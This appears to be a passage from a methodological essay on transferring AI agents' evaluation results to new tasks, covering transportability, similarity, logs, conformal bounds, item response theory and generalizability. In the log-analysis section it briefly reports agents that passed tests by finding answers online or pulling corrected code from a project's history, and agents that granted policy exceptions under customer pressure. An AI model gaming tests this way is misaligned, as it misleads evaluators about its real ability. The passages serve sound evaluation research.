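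The same paper gives an algorithm that works for any selection diagram. It either returns a transport formula for a causal effect or finds a structure in the diagram, called an s-hedge, that shows no formula exists. Bareinboim and Pearl also prove that the three rules are complete, meaning that together with ordinary probability they can derive a formula whenever one exists. If the algorithm finds an s-hedge, more derivation won't help, and people need different data or stronger assumptions. For example, they might assume that the effects of two causes add, whereas the algorithm allows any cause to change the effect of any other. Completeness doesn't guarantee that the diagram is right. The formulas also use exact probabilities, so a valid formula can still give a poor estimate from eight results.

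### Bounds when there is no exact answer

Even without a formula for an effect, the data and the diagram may rule out some of its possible values. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect partially transportable if the data and diagram confine its probability to a range narrower than 0 to 1. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) develops one way to find such a range, by breaking the quantity into separate causal factors, calculating those that carry over exactly and putting bounds on the rest.

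Suppose 20% of the customer's projects use a familiar database system and have tests, 50% use a familiar system and have no tests, and 30% use the new, unfamiliar system. The familiar systems contribute (20% × 31/42) + (50% × 4/8), or about 40 percentage points, to the overall success rate. The new system contributes between 0 and 30 points, so the overall rate is between 40% and 70%. That whole range is below the trust threshold of 75%, so the company shouldn't let the agent do these migrations unsupervised, whatever the agent's success rate on the new system.

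Ameur and colleagues calculate bounds in the same way for agents whose runs are unlike any that people have graded. In one of their examples, 20% of an agent's runs fall outside the graded types, and its success rate must be between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%. Applying the judge's error rates on short runs to long ones gives an estimate of 43.1%, which is below that range.

Further assumptions can narrow the bounds. If the engineers are confident that the agent succeeds on the new database system at least 20% of the time, but no more often than on the familiar ones, the range for the customer's projects shrinks from 40–70% to about 46–57%. If unsupervised work requires a success rate of 60%, that would be enough to refuse it. These ranges don't include chance error in the rates, which is large here because the rate without tests comes from so few results.

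Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, look for the worst error rate that a fixed classifier could have in a new setting. In principle, this means searching every causal model that fits both the data and the selection diagram for the one in which the classifier does worst. The error rates of three classifiers in one of their examples show why good results in several old settings aren't enough.

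| What the classifier uses | First old setting | Second old setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the outcome, plus a clue that is reliable only in the old settings | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes of the outcome only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| An effect of the outcome, produced in the same way everywhere | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier with the best record in both old settings does little better than chance in the new one, because its extra clue becomes pure noise there. The classifier that relies only on causes is safe but not very accurate. The third does well everywhere, even though it uses none of the direct causes, because the mechanism it depends on stays the same. An agent with excellent results for two customers could similarly be relying on something that a third customer lacks, such as consistent file names. Jalaldoust and colleagues point out that collecting more data from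 the old settings doesn't remove this kind of uncertainty.

### Where does the diagram come from?

The obvious objection to selection diagrams is that they are circular. The managers want to know whether results from old projects apply to new ones, but to draw the diagram they must already know which mechanisms are the same. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal graph. Newer methods still need much of that knowledge. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) treats exact transport as the best case on a continuum and calculates intervals for cases that fall short of it, but its method still requires the true causal graph or an accurate estimate of it.

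Pearl and Bareinboim reply that every transfer of results depends on such assumptions, and that a diagram makes them explicit. They complain that researchers usually prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Stating exactly what must be true for an agent's results to generalize is harder than warning that they may not, and it invites criticism that the warning doesn't, but it gives people something definite to check.

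A diagram of what affects success is easier to dispute in detail than a choice of comparison class or discount. A manager who gives each migration with tests a quarter of the weight of one without has combined judgements about tests, maintenance and familiarity into one number, and a colleague who disagrees can only propose another number. With a diagram, the colleague can object that a particular node is missing. The two managers disagree about whether familiarity affects success. If it does, they need to find out which past projects were unfamiliar; otherwise, they can leave it out of the diagram.

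But making an assumption explicit doesn't make it true. A diagram with one S-node can look precise even though the people who drew it overlooked other differences. If they add an S-node for every mechanism they are unsure about, they may end up with so many that no correction formula exists. The method shows which mechanisms have to be the same, but people need other evidence that they are.

A small trial with the new customer could help test the 55% estimate. If the true success rate there were 55%, the chance of two or fewer successes in ten randomly chosen migrations would be only about 3%, so such a result would be strong evidence that the estimate is too high. It would not show why the estimate was too high. An unmeasured difference could be responsible, or the agent may have been lucky to succeed at four of the eight old migrations without tests.

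### Use in evaluating agents

No published evaluation appears to have used a selection diagram to predict an AI agent's success rate on new tasks. Frattini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that, as far as they knew, nobody had adopted transportability methods in software engineering research, and their own simulation concerns people who use AI. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, have also largely not adopted the tools for answering questions such as whether an intervention that makes one model more honest on certain prompts would also work on other prompts or models.

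Some recent work uses parts of the method. Ameur and colleagues come closest. They use an independence condition, a check for overlap and bounds where overlap fails, but they transport a judge's error rates between agents. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reweights older results to estimate a deployed model's current performance, under the same two conditions as the transport formula. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that changing the mix of tasks can change an agent's measured reliability, and separates performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on a wider population of tasks.

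There is another reason to doubt a missing S-node when the agent is a language model. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers models whose choices vary with features that don't matter to the evaluator, such as how a problem is framed. An evaluator might reasonably leave those features out of *z*. But if the model responds to them, a loss that is small on one set of tests may be large on another that is equivalent in every respect the evaluator cares about.

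Even a correct transport formula supports only one step in the argument for trusting an agent. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends following the rules of transportability whenever a claim about a new setting is causal, but warns that the later steps need their own evidence. For example, an estimate that 55% of the new customer's migrations will succeed does not show whether reviewers would catch the 45% that fail. A separate study of the company's reviewers would help only if the failures they saw were similar to those this agent would produce in the customer's projects.

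## What justifies calling two tasks similar?

Anyone who draws a selection diagram has to decide which mechanisms are the same in the old and new projects. People often justify this decision by saying that the projects are similar. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Nelson Goodman (1972) argued that saying this means very little until one specifies a respect in which they are similar.

### Similar in what respect?

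Goodman, an American philosopher, pointed out that any two things have some property in common. Counting shared properties doesn't show which things are more similar, because if every class of things is treated as a property, as he does, every pair shares the same number. Suppose the world contained only the new migration, an old migration and a bug fix. The two migrations share two classes, one with just the two of them and one with all three things. The new migration and the bug fix also share two classes. With *n* things, each of the other *n* − 2 can be in or out of a class that contains a given pair, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

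Goodman argues that a property's importance depends on who is comparing and why. This responds to the objection most people would raise, that lacking tests is an important property of a project while belonging to an arbitrary pair isn't. At an airport, a pilot compares bags by weight, and a passenger compares them by owner and destination. In another of his examples, one glass holds plain water, a second holds colourless hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured red by a drop of dye. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

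Predictions have the same problem. Goodman agreed that the future will be like the past, because whatever happens will be like the past in some way. Wherever the next measurement in a series falls, some curve runs through it and all the earlier ones, even if the earlier ones lie on a straight line and we may expect the next to lie on it too.

Saying how two tasks are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary. Saying that two migrations are similar in lacking tests only means that both lack tests. Goodman therefore thought that "is similar to" is little more than "a blank to be filled". Psychologists have since defined similarity precisely, for example as a score that adds up the features two things share and subtracts those that only one of them has. But someone still has to choose the features and their weights for each purpose.

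Predicting whether an agent will succeed requires comparing tasks in the respects that affect its success. This removes much of the variation that troubled Goodman, because whether tests help an agent depends on the agent and not on who is asking. An agent that can read only part of a project's code at a time may find a migration much harder in a large project than in a small one, while an agent that can read all of it at once may not. Two tasks can therefore be similar for one agent and different for another, and a human engineer's sense of which tasks are alike may be wrong for both.

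*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) distinguishes three levels at which two settings can differ in a relevant respect. Suppose tests help an agent because it runs them and fixes what they catch. A new customer may have tests in fewer of its projects, so the feature is less common. Its tests may cover less of the code, so each test suite helps less. Or the agent may lack permission to run them, so they don't help at all. The transport formula corrects only for the first difference. Khosrowi's own example is extra tuition, which might help pupils in one place but harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Adjusting for how many pupils receive tuition would then make the prediction worse.

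### The extrapolator's circle

The objection that selection diagrams are circular is an example of what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, explains the problem. People extrapolate because they can't study the case they care about directly. But to show that this case works like one they have studied, they seem to need detailed knowledge of how it works, which would make extrapolation unnecessary. For example, suppose that in the old projects, asking an agent for tests leads to working tests, and working tests lead to successful migrations. If engineers confirm both steps in the new projects, they have already learned that asking helps there, and the old results add nothing.

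One approach is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, which Steel calls simple induction. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least about the two cases. For example, a manager who has never opened the unfamiliar project has no specific reason to expect trouble in it, so she could assume that an agent's past success will carry over.

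Steel prefers a method he calls comparative process tracing, in which researchers compare only the stages of a process where a relevant difference is likely. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice, so it was unclear which animal was the better guide to humans. Whether a poison causes cancer often depends on how the body processes it, so researchers had reason to look there. All three species handled aflatoxins similarly in the first phase of processing, but in the second, mice made them harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore choose the rat without tracing the whole path from exposure to cancer in humans.

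Late stages are especially informative. Suppose every effect of the poison on cancer has to pass through one stage near the end. If exposure changes that stage in humans as it does in rats, researchers don't need to examine the earlier stages, because any differences there were not enough to block the effect. This supports the conclusion that the poison has some effect in humans, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of its size. Trott notes that humans had more of the DNA damage linked to aflatoxins than rats did, so the effect in rats might be a lower bound on the effect in humans. Someone with a trust threshold for an agent would need a similar estimate or bound, because knowing that the agent sometimes succeeds in unfamiliar projects isn't enough.

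Khosrowi doubts that the method helps with predictions if researchers rely only on statistical data from the new setting. In the aflatoxin case, researchers already had data on who had eaten the poison and who had developed cancer, and they wanted to know whether the poison had caused the cancer. Someone planning a new policy has no such data. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region because people hung them over their beds, but people in another region might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever received a net, researchers can't learn how people will use them from a survey of nets and infections.

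The managers are in the same position if the agent has never worked in the new project. But Khosrowi suggests ways to study parts of a process without carrying out the whole policy. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net. A software team can do even better by running the agent on part of a task and watching it.

### What logs can add

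*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's log into what the agent received, the steps it took, and what it submitted along with the grade. The steps include its tool calls, the resulting error messages, and often its written reasoning. A team can search the logs of old tasks for the stages where the agent tends to go wrong.

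Suppose the agent begins every migration by listing the tables the change will affect. According to the logs of the eight migrations without tests, this list was complete in the four that succeeded and incomplete in the four that failed. An engineer could ask the agent for the same list in the new project and check it by hand before the agent changes any data. If the list is complete, the new project resembles the four successes at the stage where the other four went wrong.

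The agent might still go wrong later, for example by converting dates to the wrong format. The engineer could guard against this by checking the finished migration script, because the agent changes the data only through that script. But an engineer who reads the script closely enough to be sure it works has reviewed the migration and no longer needs the agent's record. Comparing the tasks at an earlier stage saves more of that review but leaves more room for undetected differences.

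A pattern in eight logs may also be a coincidence. If a feature is present in four of the eight migrations at random, the chance that those four are exactly the successes is one in 70. Someone who searches through dozens of features may easily find one that fits perfectly by chance. Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing down precise criteria for a behaviour and checking them against human judgements on logs that nobody used to develop them. They also warn against making causal claims without an experiment. The team could give the agent a complete list of tables in some new migrations and see whether it succeeds more often in those.

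Reading the logs can also reveal that an agent succeeded by finding the answer instead of working it out. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the answers to test questions online, or recovered a later, corrected version of the code from a project's history. A real new task has no corrected version to find, so these successes should count for little even if the two tasks look identical.

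Kirgis and colleagues used τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated airline customers, as their case study. In the logs, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the share of tasks that an agent passed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. They then looked at tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception to company policy. Agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the corrected benchmark, but the GPT-4 Turbo agent gave in about four times as often. An airline whose customers often push for exceptions would have learned little about this difference from the scores.

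Reading logs at this scale requires language models as judges, which can also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognizing a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. That seems right for behaviour like an unauthorized refund but is less clear for a missing table, because a judge can detect the omission only if it can identify which tables the migration affects.

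### Guarantees based on distance

We can measure how far apart the old and new tasks are as a whole, instead of looking for relevant respects one by one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distributions cover both tasks and their outcomes, "the agent succeeds" is one such event, so the success rates in the two settings can't differ by more than the total variation distance.

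This guarantee always holds, but to calculate the distance we would need to know how the new tasks turn out. If we make the same assumption as the transport formula, we need only the distance between the recorded features. In the new customer's projects, 20% have tests, compared with 84% before, so that distance is 64 points. The old success rate was 70%, so the new customer's rate must be between 6% and 100%.

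The transport formula gave 55%. The 15-point change is the share of projects that differ (64%) multiplied by the gap between success rates with and without tests (24 points). The distance bound is much wider because it allows for tests making the difference between certain success and certain failure. For a single migration whose combination of features never occurs in the record, the distance is 100 points, so the bound excludes no success rate.

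Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that nobody can estimate total variation distance accurately from a finite sample without knowing more about the distributions. They replace it with a distance that considers only a limited class of prediction rules. For an agent, one such rule might be to predict success if a project has tests and failure if it doesn't. For every rule in the class,

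error on new tasks ≤ error on old tasks + *d*/2 + λ

with a further allowance for chance when *d* comes from samples. Here *d*/2 is the largest difference between the two settings in how often any two rules in the class disagree. A team can estimate it from descriptions of the old and new tasks, without any outcomes. In practice, the researchers approximate distances of this kind by training a program to tell old cases from new ones. If it does badly, the settings are close in the respects it can use.

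The last term, λ, is the smallest that the sum of a single rule's error rates on the old and new tasks can be. To calculate it, we need outcomes for the new tasks, which are what we wanted to predict. Suppose a new customer's tasks look exactly like the old ones, but the agent now fails wherever it used to succeed and succeeds wherever it used to fail. Then *d* is zero, but every rule's two error rates add up to 100%, so λ is 100%. We could not detect this change from descriptions of the tasks.

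For the invented record, the bound is useless whatever the exact value of λ. Any rule that uses only the presence of tests is wrong on at least 30% of the old migrations, so λ is at least 30%. Adding the rule's own error of 30% and the distance of 64 points gives a bound of at least 124%, and an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. The theorem is useful only if some rule predicts outcomes well in both settings, and no rule based only on tests can do that here, because tests alone don't determine whether this agent succeeds.

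A third kind of guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a method for putting limits on the next result. Suppose a team records how many minutes an engineer spends repairing the agent's work after each task. If the next repair time is exchangeable with the nine recorded so far, it is equally likely to fall in any of the ten gaps between and around them, like the balls on the table in the rule of succession. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no longer than the longest of the nine.

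Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, work out how much of this guarantee remains if the results aren't exchangeable. Before looking at the results, the team gives each one a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1, with smaller weights for tasks that seem less like the new one. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes out the resulting guarantee. For a limit designed to hold with probability 1 − α, the actual probability is at least

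1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σ wⱼ)

Each *dᵢ* is the total variation distance between the distribution of the sequence of results and its distribution after the *i*th result is swapped with the new one. If the results are exchangeable, swapping doesn't change the distribution, so every *dᵢ* is zero and the weights don't weaken the guarantee.

For the migration without tests, suppose this distance is 5 points for each of the eight old migrations without tests and 30 points for each of the 42 with tests. If every result has a weight of 1, a limit designed to hold 90% of the time is guaranteed to hold at least 65% of the time. Lowering the weight of the migrations with tests to a quarter raises this to 72%. Ignoring them would reduce the shortfall from 90% to about 4 points, but eight results are too few to set a 90% limit. Even if they were exchangeable with the new one, the new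 repair time would have a one in nine chance of being the longest, which is more than the 10% that a 90% limit allows. The team faces the same compromise between similarity and number of results when it chooses how far to narrow a comparison class.

The distances of 5 and 30 points are invented. The team can't measure the real ones, because they depend on the probable outcomes of a new task that nobody has attempted. The theorem therefore doesn't identify which past tasks are similar to the new one, but the team can use it to work out how much their guarantee weakens if they choose the wrong ones, which is more than they can learn from an ordinary conformal limit.

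### Difficulty as the only respect

Item response theory takes the opposite approach to a general measure of distance and compares tasks in one respect, their difficulty. Psychologists developed it for exams, and Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply it to coding agents. In its simplest form, each agent has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty β, and

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

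If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if two units higher, and falls to 27% if one unit lower. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties from a table of which agents succeeded at which tasks. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would not change these chances, so researchers fix the scale, for example by setting the average ability to zero.

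Under this model, two tasks are similar if they are equally difficult, whatever they are about. The model also explains why an agent that succeeds at a hard task will probably succeed at an easier one, but not the other way round. A distance between tasks can't represent this asymmetry in the evidence because it is the same in both directions.

In the invented record, the agent's estimated success rates are 97% on bug fixes and 69% on migrations. If every task within each class is equally difficult, migrations are about 2.8 units harder. A weaker agent that succeeds at 80% of bug fixes should then succeed at only about 20% of migrations. The model also implies that if one agent is better than another at bug fixes, it must be better at migrations too. It can't represent an agent that specializes in migrations, so its usefulness depends on how much agents' strengths differ between kinds of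 task.

A task nobody has attempted has no fitted difficulty. The managers could estimate the difficulty by running a few other agents of known ability on a copy of the new project. If they can't, they have to predict it from what they know about the task.

### Predicting difficulty before anyone tries

Ge and colleagues made such predictions for four coding benchmarks. They described each task with an embedding and with 15 ratings from a language model. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar content usually get similar lists. The ratings covered properties such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires. The researchers then fitted a linear formula that predicted difficulty from these descriptions, and combined each new task's predicted difficulty with each agent's known ability.

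Ge and colleagues measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. For new tasks from a benchmark they had already used, the combined descriptions scored 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for predicting each agent's average success rate on every task. On two benchmarks they had left out entirely, the best scores were 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for a simpler prediction. Difficulties fitted to the actual results scored about 0.91 on both. They call the predictions for unseen benchmarks a coarse first estimate.

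The descriptions drew on each task's tests and reference solution as well as the problem statement and the code. Our managers wouldn't have a reference solution for the new migration, because that is what they need the agent to write. When the ratings were based on the problem statement alone, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, was 0.79 instead of 0.85.

A score like 0.70 also looks better than it is. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, show why by writing out what AUC measures. Take a success by one agent and a failure by another. The prediction puts them in the right order if

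θ − θ′ > β̂ − β̂′

where θ and β̂ are the ability and predicted difficulty for the success, and θ′ and β̂′ are those for the failure. If someone predicts the same difficulty for every task, the right-hand side is zero. AUC then depends only on how often the success came from the more able agent, which is more than half the time because more able agents succeed more.

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and one succeeds at 90 and the other at 30. The better agent has three-quarters of the successes, and the weaker one has seven-eighths of the failures. A predictor that ranks the better agent higher but assigns every task the same difficulty gets an AUC of 0.81, counting ties as half, even though it provides no information about which tasks are hard.

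Krsteski and Meyer found the same effect in real data on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including coding, mathematics, web browsing and office work. Giving every task the same difficulty scored 0.715, and giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark scored 0.806. The difficulties fitted to the results scored 0.937. A method can therefore get well over half the way from chance to this maximum without distinguishing between tasks in the same benchmark.

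The results of Ge and colleagues still have some value. On known benchmarks, they compared their predictions with each agent's average success rate, which treats every task as equally difficult, so the improvement must come from information about the tasks. But on unseen benchmarks, their method used both the model and its scaffold, while the simpler prediction used only the model's success rate, so some of the improvement may come from knowing more about the agents.

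Krsteski and Meyer compared the predicted and fitted order of difficulty within each benchmark, to measure only what a description reveals about tasks. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With all their features, the correlation was 0.399 on new tasks from known benchmarks and 0.225 on benchmarks left out of the fitting. In a variant of the analysis, the predictions identified the harder of two tasks about 68% of the time on known benchmarks and 60% on left-out ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

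Embeddings alone did much worse. Their rank correlation was 0.107 on known benchmarks and 0.017 on unseen ones, while the length of the task's text alone reached 0.086 and 0.101. On unseen benchmarks, then, a task's length was more useful than its similarity in content to old tasks. Goodman's argument would lead us to expect this. Two descriptions can resemble each other in subject, vocabulary and format, none of which need affect whether an agent succeeds. For example, a request to rename a database column reads much the same whether one program uses the database or fifty do, though the rename may be much harder with fifty.

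The result doesn't rule out better measures of text resemblance. Krsteski and Meyer used one fairly small embedding model, and they say stronger ones might change the conclusion. They also applied it to a language model's written reasoning about each task instead of the original description. Another language model's uncertainty about each successive word of that reasoning was a more useful signal, with correlations of 0.193 and 0.137. This may work better because it depends partly on how a model handles the task, and agents also rely on language models to solve it.

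Two tasks can have the same correctly estimated difficulty and still differ in a relevant way. Krsteski and Meyer warn that fitted difficulty also reflects things like unclear instructions, unfair grading and whether agents have seen the task before. They examined two tasks from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Agents succeeded only 9% of the time on one that lacked information they needed, although its description suggested average difficulty. On the other, agents succeeded 72% of the time, more often than its description suggested, and there was evidence that models had seen the problem during training. Two examples can't show how well this comparison works in general, but they illustrate why equal difficulty isn't enough to call tasks similar. If an agent succeeded at an old migration because its model had seen that project's code in training, the success is weak evidence about an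 equally difficult migration in a private project.

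## How far do agents' results carry over between kinds of task?

Evaluators can study how well success at one kind of task predicts success at another by running many agents on many kinds of task and seeing which differences between the agents persist. A model's lead at coding is evidence about web browsing and customer service if the model also beats its rivals at those, but not if it leads only at coding or only in one scaffold. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book, gives a way to measure how much of the variation in scores persists across tasks and scaffolds and how much is specific to some of them.

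### Splitting up the variation

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to AI agents. For each benchmark, they treat the log-odds that an agent succeeds at a task as a sum:

average + task + model + scaffold + (model × task) + (scaffold × task) + (model × scaffold)

The model term is the advantage a model has on every task and in every scaffold. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, a model has a positive model × scaffold term if it does better in one scaffold than we would expect from how good each is in general. Each kind of term has a variance, V, which is large if the terms differ a lot.

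The generalizability coefficient is then

signal / (signal + noise)

The signal is the variance from the differences we want to measure, and the noise is the variance from everything else that could change the ranking. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores we would get by averaging over every task and scaffold of the kind we care about.

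What counts as noise depends on the question. If someone wants to rank models and has tested each on *n* tasks in each of *k* scaffolds, the coefficient is

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold)/k + V(rest)/(nk)]

where "rest" includes chance. The difficulty of the tasks doesn't appear, because a task that is equally hard for every model leaves their order unchanged. If someone instead wants to rank agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, the scaffold's contribution is part of the signal:

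signal = V(model) + V(scaffold) + V(model × scaffold)

noise = [V(model × task) + V(scaffold × task) + V(rest)]/n

The two coefficients can be far apart for the same data, as some invented variances show.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 1.0 |
| Scaffold | 0.5 |
| Model × scaffold | 1.0 |
| Model × task | 0.5 |
| Scaffold × task | 1.0 |
| Rest | 3.3 |

With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the coefficient is 0.96 for agents but 0.65 for models. Running 5,000 tasks would raise the coefficient for models only to 0.67, because extra tasks don't reduce the model × scaffold term. Using four scaffolds with the original 50 tasks would raise it from 0.65 to 0.78.

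### What agent benchmarks can rank

Hardy and colleagues mainly used 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Princeton researchers run. Its nine benchmarks cover tasks including web browsing, scientific programming, bug fixing and airline customer service. The attempts cover 54 models (counting different reasoning settings as different models) and 13 scaffolds. But each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, typically a general-purpose one and one built for that benchmark.

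The coefficient for agents was between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark, but for the underlying models it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. So a team can rely on the ranking to choose a finished agent for more of the same work, but often can't rely on it to choose a model for its own scaffold.

Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised the coefficient for models by at most about 0.10. In the extreme case, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks called Online-Mind2Web, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. A benchmark with a low coefficient isn't necessarily worthless, since the coefficient can also be low because the models are too close in ability to tell apart. Hardy and colleagues stress that their figures hold for this group of models and scaffolds. The estimates of scaffold effects are also rough because each benchmark had so few scaffolds.

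Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks helped much more. A model may be unusually good at one benchmark, and using *b* benchmarks divides the noise from these strengths by *b*. For the same total number of tasks, the projected coefficient for models was about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine. About 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would give a coefficient of about 0.71 and cost roughly $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

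We can use 0.44 and 0.75 to estimate how much models' strengths on particular benchmarks vary. These figures imply that the noise is 1.27 times the signal with one benchmark and 0.33 times with nine. If only the part divided by *b* has changed, that part is about 1.06 times the signal with one benchmark, so models' strengths on particular benchmarks vary about as much as their general ability does.

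This limits how well we can predict a model's performance on one new kind of task from a broad record. Averaging over nine benchmarks cancels much of the specific variation in the old scores, but the model will have a new specific strength or weakness on the tenth. Suppose we know two models' general abilities exactly, and one is a standard deviation better than the other. If specific strengths are normally distributed with the spread we just calculated, the better model would still score lower on about a quarter of new benchmarks.

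Hardy and colleagues also checked their estimates of general ability against four outside benchmarks, which cover function calling, command-line work, bug fixing and customer service. For each comparison, they excluded from the estimate any of the nine benchmarks that overlapped with the outside one. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.79 for their estimates and 0.46 for a simple average of each model's benchmark scores.

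These comparisons used only 6, 7, 7 and 20 models. In the smallest, the estimates correctly ordered 14 of the 15 pairs of models, while the simple average correctly ordered 10. Removing any single model never reversed the estimates' advantage on any of the four benchmarks, but the 95% interval for the improvement included zero on each. The results support the idea that some general ability carries over to new benchmarks, but they don't establish how much better the new method measures it.

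### A good ranking without a success rate

An agent that beats all its rivals at bug fixes and migrations might also beat them at redesigning payment systems, yet succeed at only 20% of the redesigns. Its top ranking would carry over, but a manager who trusted it with a redesign because of that ranking would usually be wrong.

Agents' rankings can carry over to a new kind of task even when their success rates don't, because the difficulty of the new tasks cancels out when we compare agents but not when we estimate one agent's success rate. Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of scores separately and found it substantially lower than the reliability of rankings on every benchmark. Their coefficients of 0.935 and above are for rankings, so they give no reason to think that an agent's 69% on past migrations will be close to its success rate on the next ones.

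A manager can use a ranking to choose an agent. To decide whether to let that agent work unsupervised, the manager has to compare its probability of success with the trust threshold. If other agents have already tried the new kind of task, the manager can estimate this probability by adjusting their success rate for the chosen agent's usual gap from them. If no agent has tried it, the top-ranked agent could have almost any success rate.

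### What a new scaffold does to an old record

When a team moves its model to a new scaffold, the resulting agent has no record. Discarding the old agent's record seems wasteful, since the model hasn't changed. Ge and colleagues found that the abilities of model and scaffold are nearly additive on coding benchmarks. If that holds, the team has a simple way to keep using the old record.

Suppose other models do 0.5 units better on the log-odds scale in the new scaffold than in the old one. If abilities add, the agent in the invented record should improve by the same amount, so its estimated success rate would rise from 97% to 98% on bug fixes, from 69% to 79% on migrations, and from 50% to 62% on migrations without tests. The team would not have to run its own model to get these estimates.

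Hardy and colleagues define inter-scaffold reliability as the expected correlation between models' log-odds scores in two scaffolds on the same tasks. It was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, with a 95% range from nearly 0 to 0.58. On a benchmark like Online-Mind2Web, knowing which model is best in one scaffold tells you little about which is best in another.

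The two findings are more compatible than they look. Ge and colleagues studied coding, while web browsing gave the lowest reliability here. A general-purpose scaffold and one made for a particular benchmark also probably differ more than two ordinary coding scaffolds do. A ranking of models can be unreliable even when model and scaffold abilities are nearly additive. If a scaffold typically helps or hurts a particular model by 0.3 units more than expected, a predicted 50% chance of success is off by only about 7 percentage points, but that is enough to change the order of models whose abilities differ by 0.2.

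A scaffold can change which tasks an agent succeeds at without changing its overall score, which is a more serious problem for the managers. From the pooled data, Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that, apart from overall differences between models and between scaffolds, success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model.

For example, suppose a new scaffold makes the agent run the project's tests after every change and stops it if there are none. In the old scaffold, the agent succeeded at 31 of 42 migrations with tests and 4 of 8 without. In the new one, it might succeed at 34 of 42 and 1 of 8. The total is 35 of 50 both times, so comparing overall scores would show no change. But the rule of succession's estimate for a migration without tests falls from 50% (5/10) to 20% (2/10).

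The additive correction is therefore reasonable for a whole mix of familiar coding tasks, but much less reasonable for one small class of task. The team would use its time better by rerunning, in the new scaffold, the eight migrations that have no tests than by rerunning eight bug fixes, even though bug fixes are three-quarters of the agent's work.

### Software, mathematics and using a screen

METR's time horizons let us compare less similar kinds of work, because they measure every task by how long it takes a person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Results were similar for software tasks, mathematics contests and science questions. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating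 a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

In METR's formula, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by a fixed amount, about 1.8 for METR's software tasks. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is a difference of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If screen tasks get harder with length at the same rate, an agent that succeeded at half of the software tasks of some length would have succeeded at only 2–4% of screen tasks that take people just as long. A manager who matched tasks by how long they take people would have greatly overestimated the agent's success on screen tasks.

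Inaccurate data can't easily explain a gap this size. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's main software results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had worse data for screen tasks, often only an overall score for each model, but its estimates would have to be wrong by a much larger factor to explain the gap.

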